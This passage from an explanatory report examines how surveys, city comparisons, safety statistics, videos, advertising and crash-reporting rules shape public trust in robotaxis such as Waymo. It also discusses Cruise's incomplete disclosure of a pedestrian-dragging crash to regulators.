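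These gaps could exist even if riding changed nobody's mind, because people who are comfortable with the idea are more likely to ride. In TBD National Center's survey, 7% of adults had ridden. If nobody's comfort had changed, about 20% of comfortable people and 2.6% of the rest would have to have ridden, making comfortable people about eight times as likely to ride. That is quite plausible, since people with graduate degrees were about six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education. The before-and-after studies suggest that riding does have some effect, but we can't tell from the survey gaps how much.

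Riders and non-riders were equally likely to want manual control and to want the community to have a say in how transport uses AI. Familiarity may therefore reduce fear of the cars without changing people's views about who should govern them.

Comparisons between cities have the same weakness. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a survey of more than 3,000 people, published in January 2026. In Waymo's service areas, 52% of respondents thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in Waymo's areas would let their children ride, compared with 12% elsewhere. But Waymo chose where to operate, and residents of Phoenix or San Francisco may already have been more favourable to robotaxis before the cars arrived.

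Surveys before and after a launch would help separate its effect from existing differences between cities. Suppose support rose from 44% to 52% in cities where Waymo opened, and from 32% to 34% in similar cities where it did not. The final gap would be 18 points, but 12 of those existed before the launch, so the launch would account for only 6.

People who live where autonomous vehicles operate do not necessarily consider them safe. In the USC survey of Los Angeles County, 9% rated autonomous vehicles safe from accidents, compared with 12% for Uber or Lyft. The difference was not significant, so residents may consider them about equally safe.

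### When impressions fall and use rises

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' general impression of Waymo declined in 2026 while the share who would consider using it grew faster. Both can happen at once because YouGov's impression score is the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative view, whereas consideration counts only potential customers.

Suppose that, of every 100 people, 30 like Waymo, 10 dislike it and 60 have no opinion, and that 10 of the 100 would consider riding. A year later, 36 like it, 24 dislike it and 16 would consider riding. The net impression score, which is the percentage who like Waymo minus the percentage who dislike it, has fallen from 20 to 12, although more people like the company and more would consider riding. This would happen if expansion and news coverage led people to form opinions in both directions. Some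 people may also like Waymo less but ride anyway because the service is now available or cheap. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations only by surveying the same people both times.

### Statistics, videos and apologies

Safety statistics have modest effects in the available experiments. In Liu and colleagues' study, reading that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver, rather than equally safe, raised acceptance of its risk by only about 0.6 points out of 10. The study measured immediate responses to a hypothetical taxi.

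Videos can also shift opinion, at least briefly. In an American experiment, 1,765 adults saw automated vehicles as less risky and more beneficial after watching an informational video. The version of the material they received did not predict their attitudes, so the particular message may have mattered less than the attention to the subject. The researchers measured the change within the same survey, so it is unclear whether it lasted.

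One reason for small effects is that people must first trust the source. WSU's *Trust, more than knowledge, critical for acceptance of fully autonomous vehicles* (2024) reports no significant relationship between people's knowledge and their perception of risk, except through trust. This is a correlation, and it may arise because trusting people read more about the cars. Better information can also raise the standard people apply. JD Power found in 2026 that consumers' expectations were growing faster than their comfort. It also found that 54% had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% had high trust in one to carry children.

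*Exploring the general acceptance factor for shared automated vehicles* suggests that how companies present safety information could be decisive and calls for experiments on it. A useful experiment would compare how people respond to a percentage alone and to crash counts for the cars and for human drivers, tell them who checked the figures, and question them again after several months.

Explanations after a failure also have limits. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and then apologised, explained itself, promised to improve or denied the fault. None of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denial worked worst. This is the right result if the robot keeps making the same mistake, because fully restoring trust in an unrepaired machine would make calibration worse.

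### Informing and persuading

Informing people means helping them match their beliefs to the evidence, whichever way that moves them, while persuasion starts from the conclusion the sender wants them to reach. Both can use the same true statement. Waymo's own figure of 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles would correct someone who had guessed 200. An advertisement that led the same person to guess 20 would replace their overestimate with an underestimate, raising their trust without making the car any more trustworthy.

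MediaPost's *Ride Share Companies Waymo, Lyft Lean Into Safety, Cost Savings* (2026) reported that Waymo began its first national brand campaign in June 2026, timed to the football World Cup. Advertising a good safety record is fine, but a road worker who read a claim of 82% fewer injury crashes would not have learned about the closed-lane failures behind the November 2026 recall.

Public-interest researchers can also move from informing people to persuading them. Suraci suggests that "leveraging this knowledge gap" about road casualties could help to build support for automated vehicles. Telling people how many casualties human drivers cause is informative, since most people underestimate the number, but choosing facts because they increase support is persuasion. People who notice that motive may discount the facts. One test is whether the researchers would publish the same figure just as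 prominently if it became less favourable to their case.

Free first rides, which Wang and colleagues propose to attract customers, are also mostly persuasion. They let people find out whether they like the service, but they also make people more confident that it is safe, even though a first ride provides almost no information about serious crashes.

### Voluntary and compulsory disclosure

Outsiders can check such claims against published records. In a comment on Waymo's safety page, David Zuby of IIHS predicted that the company's release of crash and mileage data would support independent research and foster public trust. The data include some of Waymo's weaker results. In one version, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark at intersections, but only 44% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

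Companies with good safety records have more reason to publish them voluntarily, and they can stop if their records get worse. When a competitor publishes nothing, the public can't tell whether it has a poor record or just wants to protect commercial information. Compulsory reporting removes the choice of whether to disclose, but Teoh and colleagues note that the US rules still cover crashes and not mileage.

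On 16 June 2025, NHTSA amended its Standing General Order to bring the crash-reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers. Companies also now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The change makes comparisons with police data easier and spares regulators many reports of minor damage, but crash counts from before and after it aren't directly comparable. Of the 736 earlier incidents that Teoh and colleagues assessed, only 22% were clearly or possibly serious enough for a police report. If companies had reported only those, the count would have fallen by 78% with no improvement in safety. Regulators may also miss some early warnings, because a minor collision can reveal a fault that will later injure someone.

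Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of both the video it showed journalists and its report to NHTSA, but only the report led to a criminal charge, because federal rules required a description of what happened after the crash. Among pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh whose opinion of autonomous vehicles had not changed after the Uber crash, those who wanted manufacturers to report safety concerns to the authorities were less likely to rate the vehicles as safe, according to *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*. They may have had omissions like Cruise's in mind.

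Mandatory reporting works only if someone examines what companies submit. NHTSA received the full Cruise video on 3 October, the day after the crash, while the company's written account still left out the dragging. Regulators who require raw video as well as a written account need staff to compare the two.
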